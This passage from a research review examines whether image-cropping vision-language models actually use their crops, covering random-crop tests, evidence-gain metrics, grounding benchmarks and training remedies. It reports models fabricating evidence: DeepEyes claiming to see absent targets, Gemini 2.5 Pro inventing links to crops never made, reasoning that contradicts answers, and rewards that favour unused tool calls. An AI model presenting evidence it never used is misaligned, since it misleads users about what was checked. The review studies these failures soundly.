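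When a model corrects its answer after cropping, the crop may not be the reason, because the model also wrote more text and had a second chance to think. Ma and colleagues had two people and Gemini 3 Pro judge the corrected answers. The judges agreed that the crop had helped in 174 of 187 cases for Qwen3-VL but in only 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Replacing every crop

In the second test, Wang and colleagues' software intercepted every crop request and returned a crop of the same size from a random place in the same image. The model then continued as usual and could request more crops. The team rejected the simpler method of keeping the model's original text and swapping only the crops, because text written after a real crop already reflects what that crop showed.

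The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | V\*Bench, no tool | Real crops | Random crops | VisualProbe, no tool | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 44.2 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 45.7 | 8.8 |
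| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 11.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 33.7 | 55.0 | 2.4 |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with its own, which agrees with the earlier finding that it got one fewer question right when noise replaced its crops. In one example, DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of and guessed rubber. It requested a crop to confirm, received pure noise, and wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material". The near-zero result for Thyme is weaker evidence because Thyme made only 0.1 calls per question on V\*Bench, so there was little to replace.

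The accuracy of Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models collapsed, but this doesn't mean that nearly all of it depends on their crops, because they score above 80% on V\*Bench without any. The models often detected that a crop did not match their request and called for another. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1, and 84.8% of its rollouts reached the limit of 12 calls, as did 59.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Rollouts that ended at the limit without an answer counted as wrong.

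Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on V\*Bench and forced an answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0%, Qwen3-VL-4B 69.6% and Mini-o3 36.6%. They take the remaining drop as a sign that useful evidence was lost. Some of the drop must have another cause, since all three models still scored well below their results with no tool. Real crops added only 6.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*Bench, while random crops with a forced answer took away 18.1. A series of irrelevant pictures can mislead a model or fill its context with failed attempts. The test is therefore a good way to check whether a model reacts to its crops but a poor measure of how much they help.

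The result also depends on what replaces the crop. With black images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops, because it sometimes treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the overview. Mini-o3 scored 13.6%, even lower than with random crops.

This kind of test works on closed models, as long as the tester controls what the tool returns. Chen and colleagues returned black images to nine models. The table gives percent accuracy for five of them.

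| Model | VisualNeedle, no tool | Real crops | Black crops | V\*Bench, real crops | Black crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 56.0 | 12.0 | 97.4 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1 | 48.0 | 13.3 | 96.9 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 8.3 | 97.4 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.8 | 19.3 | 10.0 | 93.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 92.7 | 85.3 |

On VisualNeedle, black crops removed the whole benefit of the tool, so these models were using what the crops showed. Chen and colleagues stress that scores on V\*Bench stayed high with black crops, so older tests can overstate how well a model searches. That is fair, but GPT-5.4 still lost 21 points on V\*Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13, unlike DeepEyes, which lost nothing. The closed models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the test did not cover newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

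### Replacing a single crop

When every crop is wrong, the model's later behavior also changes, so the effect of lost evidence can't be separated from the effect of confused searching. The third test avoids this by stopping the rollout at one crop and comparing two versions that are identical up to and including the crop request and differ only in the image returned.

Wang and colleagues measure the model's leaning rather than its final answer. At a chosen point, the software adds the marker that opens an answer and reads the probability of each option letter as the next token. It rescales these to sum to 1 and computes a gap:

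g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong option, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. The software computes it before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop of the same size. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is then

VEG = (g after the real crop − g before) − (g after a random crop − g before)

The team averages over three random crops for each call. In this invented example, option A is correct.

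| Moment | P(A) | P(best wrong option) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| After the real crop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After a random crop | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The real crop raised the gap by 0.60 and the random crop raised it by 0.15, so the VEG is 0.45. The 0.15 came from making a call, regardless of what the crop showed. Without the random crop, the whole 0.60 would look like the effect of visual evidence.

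The difference is large in practice. The table gives averages over all calls on V\*Bench. A call had "almost no effect" if its VEG was between −0.01 and 0.01, and a model was "already sure" if its gap before the call was above 0.95.

| Model | Rise after the real crop | Rise after a random crop | VEG | Calls with almost no effect | Calls when already sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 81% | 37% |
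| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 56% | 64% |

DeepEyes moved strongly toward the right answer after cropping, but almost as strongly when the crop was irrelevant. Qwen3-VL-8B used its crops when its confidence was low, with VEG averaging 0.55 on those calls and about zero on calls it made when its confidence was already high. Mini-o3 often made a useful call, but it also made many that added little. Its VEG fell with each further call, from 0.10 on the first to 0.01 from the fourth on.

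A crop can also have a negative VEG. In the rollouts that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, VEG averaged −0.20, so the crops were pushing the model toward a wrong option.

VEG measures only which answer the model favors immediately after a crop, and a long rollout may still end with a different answer. It also works best with multiple-choice questions. For the open-ended VisualProbe, the team instead used the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer. The pattern was similar, but the team did not apply its thresholds to these scores because they had no fixed range.

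### Four groups of rollouts

Wang and colleagues then sorted every rollout into one of four groups, using these rules in order.

1. If the model made no call, the rollout is "no-call".
2. If the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01, the rollout is "calling without looking".
3. If the model kept cropping after its gap had passed 0.95, or if it reached the call limit, the rollout is "looking without planning".
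4. Any other rollout is "calibrated", meaning that the model used the tool with good judgment.

The table shows the percentage of V\*Bench rollouts in each group. The last two columns show the tool's effect on accuracy in percentage points, first the part from calibrated rollouts and then the total.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Points from calibrated rollouts | Total effect |
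|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | +3.3 | +5.5 |

Calibrated rollouts were a minority for every model, but they produced most of the gain wherever there was one. The clearest case is Qwen3-VL-8B, where the tool raised accuracy by 36 points in the calibrated rollouts, about 40 of the 191 questions, and made almost no difference in the rest. Results on HR-Bench 4K were similar. DeepEyes's share of calling without looking stayed between about 72% and 74% when the team changed either threshold.

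The concentration is partly expected, because the grouping uses the correct answer. A rollout counts as calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model toward the right option, which is roughly what a tool must do to improve accuracy. The rule also mislabels some rollouts in which the model looked and was misled. If a model's only crop pushed it hard toward a wrong option, the VEG is far below 0.01 and the rollout counts as calling without looking. In the rollouts that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, even the best crop had an average VEG of −0.43, so many of them are probably of this type.

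Mini-o3 fits this account less well. Its accuracy rose by 7.3 points in calibrated rollouts, by 5.9 in those without planning, and by 5.5 in those where the crops supposedly did nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute the 5.5-point gain to comparing separate runs with and without the tool, which can differ for reasons unrelated to any crop. But if random differences can be that large, the 7.3-point gain is also weak evidence that the crops helped.

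### DeepEyes gained 19 points, and the crops added none

Zheng and colleagues reported that DeepEyes scored 19 points higher on V\*Bench than an untrained model, while Wang and colleagues found that removing the tool from the trained model did not change its score there. Both can be right, because training could raise the score without the tool contributing to it.

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model at points along the way. When tested without the cropping tool, the model's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V\*Bench and from 69.3% to 73.5% on HR-Bench 4K, even though it cropped frequently during training. Most of the published gain therefore does not require a crop when the model answers. Training with only text reasoning did almost as well on V\*Bench, which is consistent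 with this.

On HR-Bench 8K, DeepEyes beat the text-only version by 12 points, but not because it looked at crops during the test. When Wang and colleagues took the tool away, DeepEyes scored 72.6%, against 72.0% with it. Training with crops may have improved the model's reading of whole images, much as distillation does. Or the text-only training may have gone badly for this benchmark, since the text-only model scored below the untrained one. Control runs by Ma and colleagues make the second explanation somewhat more likely, since models trained with and without the tool were almost equally accurate when tested without it.

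### When a look only confirms

A crop can be a useful check even when the model was already sure, though Wang and colleagues count such crops as wasted. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's "calling without looking" is of this kind, and the name is misleading because the model may well have looked and found what it expected.

The 0.95 threshold also relies on hindsight, because the gap is large only when the model is confident and right, and the model can't tell that case from being confident and wrong. A rule that skipped the crop whenever the model was confident would skip needless checks, but also checks that could have caught a mistake. Needless crops waste time and tokens, but whether making them is also poor judgment depends on how often confident answers are wrong, which the audit does not measure.

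Looking at a crop to confirm an answer is a real check only if contrary evidence could change the answer. The random crops in the VEG test do not provide contrary evidence, because they usually show something irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues came closer by replacing each model's first crop on V\*Bench with one that did not contain the target, then recording whether the model still claimed to see the target in its next step. DeepEyes did so 98.8% of the time and Pixel Reasoner 56.9%. DeepEyes's crops therefore cannot be charitably read as checks, because it would almost always have confirmed its answer whatever the crop showed.

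Researchers have run the step-level test only on open-weight models, because VEG requires the probabilities of individual tokens. Companies would have to run the test on their own closed models or give testers access to those probabilities.

### Are outcome rewards to blame?

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the reward is the cause, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model uses its crop, and a bonus for calling the tool rewards even unused crops. They call this an "RL trap". Testing this hypothesis would require training runs that differ only in the reward, which they leave to future work.

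The hypothesis fits DeepEyes, whose reward includes a bonus for right answers with a crop. It doesn't explain Mini-o3, which has no reward term for tool use and responds strongly to what its crops show. Ma and colleagues also tried a 0.1 bonus for right answers that used the tool. With Qwen2.5-VL, tool calls then corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. Little changed with Qwen3-VL.

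Zhao and colleagues instead blame the training questions. As the model improves, it can answer more of them from the overview, so it has less need to read its crops. When they repeated the DeepEyes training, the rate at which the model falsely claimed to see a missing target rose from 51.7% to 100%.

Their method, FaithTWI, keeps rewards that don't depend on what the crop shows but changes the training questions. At each stage of training, it keeps only questions that the current model answers more accurately when given the correct crop. It also adds a small reward for answering correctly without cropping on questions the model can reliably answer that way. The resulting model falsely claimed to see the target only 2.2% of the time and missed a target that was there 8.7% of the time. Cropping also became useful, raising FaithTWI's score on HR-Bench 8K from 71.5% to 77.3%.

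But the model learned to read its crops mainly from the 1,000 example rollouts it imitated first, not from the selection of questions. Zhao and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time. Without the selection and the extra reward, the rate of false claims rose only from 2.2% to 7.4%. Without the examples, it rose to 96.3%, almost the same as for DeepEyes. The examples included rollouts that recovered after a bad crop and ones that concluded the question had no answer. The rewards were the same with and without the examples, so rewarding outcomes does not by itself make a model ignore its crops, but it also did not teach a model that started without good examples to read them.

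Rewarding good crops directly may not solve the problem either. CodeV, another model in the same test, was trained with a reward for cropping the right region. It almost never reported a missing target as present, but when the crop did contain the target, it reported the target as absent 87.9% of the time.

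## Detecting hallucinated grounding

The tests with random crops show whether a model reacts to what its crops contain, but not whether the box beside an answer marks the right place or whether a sentence about the image is true. Grounding is hallucinated when the visual basis a model gives for its answer is wrong, absent or unused. This happens in at least four ways.

- The answer is right, but the box is on the wrong region. In an example from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, the question asked for the color of the hat on a child in a yellow shirt. Thyme's reasoning correctly planned to zoom in on the child, but its crop landed on irrelevant background. The answer was still correct.
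- The reasoning contains a visual claim that plays no part in the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, asked a model called ViGoRL-Spatial whether the books or the shelves in a photograph were closer to the camera. They added a false caption and a warning that it could be wrong. The model's reasoning described the shelves as closer, over and over, and then its answer was "books", which was correct.
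- The model cites a crop or a detail that does not exist. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed web links to six crops of an image, although nobody had made any.
- The model accepts a lookalike in place of an absent object. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, asked Qwen3.5-Plus whether "the magazine" was in the upper or the lower half of a photograph that contained only a newspaper. The model answered that it was in the lower half.

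### Right answers beside wrong boxes

Li and colleagues published ViEBench in January 2026. It has 200 multiple-choice questions on high-resolution images of shops, streets, industry and daily life. Annotators drew a box around the smallest area a person needs to see to answer, and senior reviewers checked every question. Half of the questions test perception, and their boxes cover an average of 0.32% of the image. The other half also require background knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and their boxes cover an average of 0.63%.

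ViEBench compares the model's crop with the human box and combines the result with the answer. The table shows the percentage of each outcome for four models.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Rollouts with a crop | Right box, right answer | Right box, wrong answer | Wrong box, right answer | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, perception | 79 | 100 | 41 | 3 | 38 | 18 |
| Mini-o3, perception | 73 | 97 | 65 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
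| Qwen3-VL-32B, perception | 81 | 93 | 71 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Thyme, perception | 77 | 16 | 38 | 0 | 44 | 19 |
| DeepEyes, reasoning | 60 | 100 | 27 | 13 | 33 | 27 |
| Mini-o3, reasoning | 58 | 97 | 47 | 28 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 74 | 95 | 56 | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| Thyme, reasoning | 69 | 7 | 29 | 0 | 57 | 14 |

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model looked in the right place. On perception questions, DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-32B were almost equally accurate, at 79% and 81%, but 38% of DeepEyes's rollouts reached the right answer with a crop of the wrong place, compared with 9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's.

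The benchmark also separates bad search from bad interpretation. About three-quarters of Mini-o3's crops hit the evidence on both kinds of question, yet its accuracy fell from 73% to 58% on the reasoning questions. In one example, Pixel Reasoner cropped the right child almost perfectly but described the child as sitting when the child was standing.

The rule for a "right box" is very loose, though. ViEBench computes

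score = max(overlap / area of the human box, overlap / area of the crop)

and accepts any crop that scores above 0.5. A crop of the whole image contains the entire human box, so the first ratio is 1 and the crop gets full marks. A crop of 10 × 10 pixels anywhere inside the human box also gets full marks, because the second ratio is 1, even if it shows nothing but a patch of color. A stricter rule would require the crop to contain most of the evidence and also to enlarge it to a readable size.

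Large crops are also more likely to contain small targets by chance. Li and colleagues found that Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models made fairly large crops, while DeepEyes made tighter ones. They conclude that the extra area does no harm, but it probably inflates the grounding scores of the models that use it. The true gap between DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-32B may therefore be smaller than the measured 38% against 9%. The gap is unlikely to be entirely an artifact of the measure, because DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with its own.

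Thyme's results seem to come from too few rollouts to interpret. On perception questions, its two shares of right answers add up to 82%, more than its overall accuracy of 77%, so the four outcomes can't be shares of all 100 questions. They appear to be shares of the rollouts with a crop. Thyme cropped on 16% of the perception questions, and counts of 6, 0, 7 and 3 out of 16 rollouts match its four percentages after rounding. On the reasoning questions, counts of 2, 0, 4 and 1 out of 7 also match. Li and colleagues take the 57% on reasoning questions as a sign that Thyme's tool calls are often redundant, but that figure seems to come from four of seven rollouts.

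Many of these questions may not need a crop. Li and colleagues chose questions that depend on tiny details so that models would have to zoom, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that DeepEyes started from, still answered 74% of the perception questions in one pass. When a model gives a right answer with a wrong box, the overview was often enough to answer the question. The box then misleads the reader, but nothing suggests that the model guessed.

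False text can also make a model draw a box in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues asked models to draw boxes around objects from 9,602 written descriptions, then repeated the test with a false hint, such as a caption placing the object on the left when it was on the right. The average overlap with the correct box fell by 6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 52% for Video-R1, a reasoning model trained from it. With the hint, 70% of Video-R1's boxes moved in the direction it suggested, compared with 34% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, though much of that 34% may be small random movement.

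### Visual claims that don't affect the answer

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper with the same main title), looked for this error in medicine. They took 100 questions from each of four test sets covering microscope slides, radiology scans and other medical images. Three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered in one pass, without cropping. The first was the original model, the second was trained further with reinforcement learning on medical text alone, and the third was trained further with reinforcement learning on medical images with text.

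Each version answered every question once with the right image, once with a plain gray image, and once with a random image from the same test set. The team then searched the reasoning for visual claims, statements that use words such as "shows", "left" or "mild" and add information not in the question. The table gives percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changed after the swap | Visual claim | Visual claim and same answer | Same answer, among responses with a visual claim |
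|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 48.2 | 68 | 38 | 54.5 |
| Trained on text | 56.2 | 50.0 | 74 | 40 | 53.4 |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8 | 39.8 | 70 | 43 | 60.9 |

In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model made a visual claim but gave the same answer when it received a different image. Among responses that contained a visual claim, 53% to 61% had the same answer with a different image.

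Zafar and colleagues call these cases hallucinated visual reasoning, but their test does not fully support that label. Suppose the question is whether the liver is normal and both scans show a normal liver. A model that examined each scan carefully would answer "yes" twice and be counted as hallucinating. The replacement image came from the same test set, so this could happen often, especially with yes-or-no questions. Each question also had only one swap, so the test does not show that an answer would stay the same whatever the image. The test also detects only the wording of the claims, not whether they are true. The team describes a manual audit of 50 cases per model but reports no results.

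The comparison between versions is more reliable, because all three answered the same questions. The version trained on images changed its answer less often than the original, although it was slightly more accurate. The difference is clearest on PMC-VQA, a set of varied medical images, where the original scored 50% with the right images and 25% with swapped ones, while the image-trained version scored 57% and 44%. Training raised the score by 7 points with the right images and by 19 with swapped ones, so most of what the model learned there did not depend on the image.

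Individual cases can also be convincing. When the team replaced an abdominal scan with a chest X-ray, the image-trained version no longer called the liver normal. The text-trained version wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal in size and shape.

Swapping the whole image is also a less sensitive test than Visual Evidence Gain, which can detect a shift toward another option even when the model's answer stays the same.

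A model can make a true claim about an image without using it to reach its answer, or base its answer on a false claim, so whether a claim is true needs a separate test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, tested the claims of models that decide whether memes are harmful and explain why. A language model split each explanation into small factual statements about the image, and a second step checked each statement against the image. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B used no tools, the images supported about 73% to 81% of its statements, depending on the test set.

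Cropping tools improved the decisions but not the explanations. Thyme was 7 to 14 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B without tools, but their shares of supported statements differed by less than 2 points. DeepEyes was 4 to 15 points more accurate than the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but its share of supported statements was 3 to 7 points lower. Statements about attributes and relations failed more often than those about which objects were present. Attributes and relations are the details a crop should clarify, and they often determine whether a meme is harmful.

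### Crops that nobody made

Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the links during a stress test. Zhao and colleagues told the model to begin its reasoning with a supplied passage that leaned toward a wrong answer. In two published examples, the model copied the passage and then, although no tool had run, added a link to "the original image" and six links to crops, supposedly as hints to help it see better.

In one example, the question was whether a printer or a bin was closer to some stationery. After listing the links, the model reconsidered the scene and correctly answered "printer". In the other example, it accepted the supplied passage and gave the wrong answer. The invented crops provided no evidence in either case, but a reader might take them as proof that the model had looked more closely.

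These examples show only that the error can occur. The team reports that it was especially common with the misleading opening but gives no rate. They also found closed models more resistant to misleading text than open ones, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the most resistant of the four they tested.

An invented crop is the easiest of the four errors to catch. The software that makes the crops can log each one, and any crop in the model's text without a matching log entry is a fabrication. The log doesn't help when the model invents a detail in a real crop, as when DeepEyes reported seeing a target in almost every crop that didn't contain it. Catching that error requires a person or another model to examine the crop.

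### A lookalike in place of an absent object

PVFH-Bench tests how models respond when a question assumes that an object exists. Wang and colleagues took 258 everyday photographs and had Qwen3.5-Plus pick one object in each and a similar-looking object that was absent. They asked four questions about every photograph. The table shows the questions for the newspaper photograph and the average accuracy, in percent, of ten models with any reasoning mode turned off.

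| Question | Correct response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.2 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 76.0 |
| Is the television in the upper or the lower half? | There is no television | 71.9 |
| Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 45.2 |

The models almost always recognized the real object. A lookalike sometimes misled them, as did a question that assumed an unrelated object was present. The combination was much harder than either one alone, with scores ranging from 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B to 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

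Turning on reasoning mode in the five models that have one lowered their average on the hardest question from 60.9% to 40.2%. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. In its reasoning about the newspaper, the model first described "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treated the object as the magazine and worked out where it was. In another example, a model concluded in its reasoning that there was no license plate in the picture, continued with "But I have to answer the question", and chose a nearby sign instead.

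The data are fairly reliable. A human check found that 113 of 114 sampled lookalikes were absent, and human graders agreed with the automatic grader on 95.5% of 200 responses. However, the scoring penalizes helpful answers. Someone who asks where the magazine is in a photograph with one newspaper probably means the newspaper, so the ideal response corrects the word and then gives the position. When a second automatic grader rescored the responses, Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, mostly because it often gave this kind of answer. The average over all ten models fell only from 45.2% to 42.4%.

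None of these models used a crop tool, so the benchmark does not show whether cropping would help. A crop might make a headline readable and show that the object is a newspaper. But a request to zoom in on the magazine presupposes that there is one, and the software returns a picture for any rectangle, so an unsuccessful search could look like a successful one.

First asking the model, in one extra call, whether the object is present would probably catch many of these errors. In more than two-thirds of the cases where a reasoning model accepted the lookalike, the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly. The 76.0% in the table suggests that this check would still miss a good number of lookalikes.

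### Rewarding the evidence

Like ToolsRL and OPO, *CodeV* (2025) rewards the crop as well as the answer. The model first imitates examples of cropping, rotating and repeated refinement. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and useful tool results, such as a relevant crop, and penalizes wrong operations and large crops that add little. The penalty on large crops closes the loophole in ViEBench's measure, since a crop of the whole image would earn nothing.

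But rewarding a model for cropping the right place does not teach it to recognize what the crop contains. In the FaithTWI tests, CodeV rarely reported a target that was absent from the crop, but it usually failed to report one that was present.

*From Illusion to Intention* (2025) proposes Visual Rationale Learning, which treats each crop as a reasoning step that can be right or wrong. Its training set contains the correct visual evidence for each task and leaves out tasks that don't require reasoning from the image. One of its rewards depends on how well the model's crops match that evidence. Leaving out those tasks may matter as much as the reward, because DeepEyes learned to ignore its crops on questions it could already answer from the overview.

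*DeFacto* (2025) trains the model on images in which software has hidden the regions that contain the evidence, so the correct answer becomes "unknown". This avoids the main weakness of the medical study, where the same answer could be right for both images. The rewards depend on the answer, the reasoning, and whether the two agree. A model could learn to respond to the covering patch instead of the missing evidence, so training also needs images in which the patch covers something irrelevant. CodeV's results suggest that a model could also learn to report missing evidence too readily.

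The content-moderation study by Wang and colleagues tested a reward that compares answers with and without tools. For each training question, a fixed model without tools writes an explanation, and software scores the share of its statements that the image supports. A rollout earns a bonus if its share is clearly higher than this reference and a penalty if it is clearly lower. Apart from this comparison, rollouts also earn credit for supported statements, format and the right decision. The table gives the percentage of supported statements for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of memes.

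| Training | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 76.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| With credit for supported statements | 81.9 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| With the comparison as well | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 95.8 |

Accuracy on Harm-C was 78.0%, compared with 74.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains in supported statements are large, but the reward and the test use the same kind of score. A model can raise that score by describing less or by sticking to obvious facts, and the trained model's explanations were shorter. An independent check by human readers would show how much of the improvement is real.

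Zhao and colleagues instead rewarded their model for a correct answer only if a language model judged that the answer followed from the reasoning. This kept the reasoning and answer consistent, which ordinary training did not. But training became unstable and often collapsed when they combined it with misleading captions. The language model also compared only the text of the reasoning and answer, so reasoning that misdescribed the image could still pass.

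### Rewriting unsupported steps

A system can also correct a model's reasoning as the model writes it, without any training. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) proposed the following procedure.

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer.
2. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, goes through the steps and finds the first one that misdescribes the image. It ignores steps that only draw a conclusion from earlier ones.
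3. The model rewrites that step, with an instruction to base it on the image. It gets up to three attempts.
4. The model continues its reasoning from the corrected step, and the check starts again.

The team then used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to judge the results. The table shows the percentage of steps about the image that were unfaithful to it, and the accuracy of the final answers, for ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model.

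| Test set | Unfaithful steps, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |

Unfaithful steps fell by roughly two-thirds or more on each set, but the effect on accuracy was less consistent. On MMVP, the procedure reduced the unfaithful steps of OpenVLThinker, another small reasoning model, from 11.8% to 2.3%, but also lowered its accuracy from 50.7% to 47.7%.

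The checker needs to be a strong model. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, the share of unfaithful steps on MMVP fell almost as much, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, 6.5% were still unfaithful. Small models apparently can't detect their own misdescriptions well enough to fix them.

Even with the strong checker, the model failed to correct 2,217 of the 5,532 flagged steps (40%) in three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues think the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe those details correctly. Some of those details may be blurred in the overview, in which case a crop could help where a rewrite can't, because the procedure gives the model no new pixels.

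The scores also depend on how reliable the judge is. In a check on 300 examples, Claude 4 Sonnet's judgments correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.93 on which steps described the image, but only 0.69 on which of those steps were unfaithful. The model that flagged the errors and the model that scored the result come from the same company and agreed almost perfectly, so the measured improvement may partly reflect shared blind spots. The answer also may not depend on the corrected description, since, as Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge, a model can go straight from the image to an answer and write the reasoning as a justification.

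### Pointing with tokens instead of coordinates

Most models write a box as four numbers, and a model can write plausible numbers that have no connection to anything in the image. *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (Hodemon, Chaouch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers with labels. Its model, Composer, turns each image into 256 visual tokens, each with its own label in the model's vocabulary. Each label appears in the input directly before its token. To refer to a motorcycle, the model lists the labels of the tokens that the motorcycle covers.

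The team compared this with a version that writes coordinates and has the same architecture and training budget, using 3,959 questions about everyday photographs. The table gives the percentage of boxes that reached each level of overlap with the correct box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| Minimum overlap | Coordinates | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.1 | 64.7 |
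| 0.75 | 39.9 | 41.6 |
| 0.95 | 6.4 | 15.4 |

Hodemon and colleagues emphasize the 9-point gain at the strictest level. The gain was only 1.6 points at the level that usually counts as finding the object, so the labels made some good boxes more exact but rarely corrected bad ones. About a third of the boxes still missed, and answer accuracy was about the same for both versions.

Labels are also too coarse for the small details that make cropping necessary. With 256 tokens, each label covers about 0.39% of the image, which is more than the 0.32% that the evidence for ViEBench's perception questions covers on average. To point at something that small, a model would have to crop first and then use the crop's labels.

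## Counting, tracing and comparing, where one good crop is not enough

Cropping an image to one region helps only if that region contains all the evidence, and many everyday questions have no such region. Counting the birds in a flock requires looking at the whole picture. Finding which socket a cable leads to requires following the cable, and checking two circuit boards for a difference requires looking back and forth between them.

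Clear crops don't guarantee a correct count, trace or comparison. Suppose a model cuts a photograph of 40 birds into 16 crops. Even if every bird is clear, the total can be wrong if the crops miss part of the picture, the model counts a bird on a boundary twice, or it adds the 16 counts incorrectly. When a model follows a cable, it uses each crop to decide where to place the next, so a mistake at one crossing sends all the later crops along the wrong cable. When it compares two regions, both may be clear, but the answer may depend on a slight bend in one outline that a description of either region would probably leave out. Oracle crops, where a person marks the relevant region, are little help in diagnosing such errors because the relevant region is nearly the whole image.

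A crop can remove the evidence. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) includes a picture in which zigzag stripes form a panda. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, misidentified the panda as a cat, a tiger or a fox in all twelve attempts. They seem to have relied on local features such as the ears and the color of the stripes, and zooming in would only have shown them more of those features.

### The ActiveVision benchmark

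In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested models on questions of this kind in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 tasks in three groups.

- Five tasks require scanning the whole image, for example to count separate fields in an aerial photograph or closed loops in a tangle of rope.
- Five require following a connected structure, such as a maze, a chain of arrows or a curve that passes labeled points.
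- Seven require comparing shapes or patterns in different places, for example counting the fabric patches that match a template.

A program first draws each puzzle from random positions, shapes and curves, so the correct answer is known. An image generator, GPT-image-2, then redraws it as a realistic photograph with the same layout. For example, a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. The random geometry is meant to stop a model from describing the image once and reasoning from the description. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, too many to describe in a sentence or two.

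Six models answered the 85 questions, five per task, at their highest reasoning effort and without tools. GPT-5.5 did best with 9 right answers (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got 3 (3.5%), and the other four got between 2 and 7. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. Without any image, GPT-5.5 got 2 questions right, about as many as the weakest models got with the images.

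More reasoning helped very little. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the cost per question almost a hundredfold and raised its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Fable 5's accuracy did not improve at 31 times the cost.

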